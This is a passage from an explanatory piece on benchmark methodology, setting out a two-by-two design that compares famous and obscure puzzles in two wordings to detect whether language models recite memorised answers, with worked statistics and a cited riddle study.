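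In the droplet experiment, the limit was one third because the three ruler scales were equally common. The three models tested reported the scale correctly once in 726 attempts. When told to ignore the video and give a fixed answer, each scored exactly one third, because that answer was right for one of the three scales. On the car wash benchmark, if the two questions in each minimal pair always had different answers, a model that ignored the constraint would get at most about half of them right. The 14 models averaged about 60%, not far above that.

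### Famous and obscure puzzles, each in two wordings

A researcher can test for recitation by comparing the wording gap on famous puzzles with the gap on obscure ones that a model can't have memorised, without measuring every feature separately. This is a two-by-two design, with two kinds of puzzle and two wordings of each.

A team writes new puzzles for the obscure group and keeps them offline. It then trivialises the puzzles in both groups, rewrites both groups in new settings by the same method, and applies the same rule for keeping or dropping items in all four cells. The scores in the table are invented.

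| Trivialised puzzles | Own wording (%) | Context-shifted (%) | Wording gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Obscure | 64 | 70 | 6 |

New stories, new names and a cleaner style raise the score on obscure puzzles by 6 points. If they help famous puzzles equally, they account for 6 of the 20 points gained on those, and the remaining 14 come from something specific to famous wording. If both groups had gained 20 points, the rewrites would simply be easier, and the experiment would provide no evidence of recitation. Testing only famous puzzles would not distinguish these two cases, because the gain would be 20 points in both.

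A larger gap on famous puzzles is evidence of recitation but not proof, because a model may instead treat an altered famous puzzle as a misprint and answer the original. Telling the model in all four cells to answer the puzzle exactly as written would make this less likely.

The groups should also be about equally difficult. Suppose scores on famous puzzles rise from 50% to 60% and scores on obscure ones rise from 90% to 94%. The famous puzzles gain more points, 10 against 4. But the odds of success rise by a factor of 1.5 for the famous puzzles and 1.7 for the obscure ones, so which group improves more depends on the scale. When both groups start from similar scores, the two scales usually agree.

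Comparing two gaps also takes more puzzles than measuring one. Suppose that in each group the model solves exactly one of the two puzzles in 44% of the pairs, as would happen if GPT-4o had gained 20 of the 64 unpuzzles and lost 8. With 64 puzzles per group, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two gaps is about 22 points, more than the 14 in the example. Detecting a 14-point difference with 80% probability would take about 320 puzzles of each kind. Repeated attempts at each puzzle would reduce that number somewhat by making the scores less noisy.

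*Reasoning or Memorization* (2026) comes close to this design. It tested models on existing and newly written *xiehouyu*, two-part Chinese sayings in which the first part works like a riddle and the answer often depends on a pun. It used human performance as the control instead of a second wording. People did about equally well on both sets, so the new riddles were probably no harder. Models from Chinese developers did substantially better on the existing sayings, while models trained mainly on English did not. The two groups of models also differ in size and openness, so training data may not be the only reason for the gap in results.

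The researchers point out that such a gap gives only a lower bound on memorisation, because a model that has memorised the existing riddles and can also solve new ones will show no gap. Likewise, the two-by-two design detects recitation only when recitation changes the score, so a model that remembers the chameleon proof but still notices the 15 purple chameleons would look the same as one that had never seen the puzzle.
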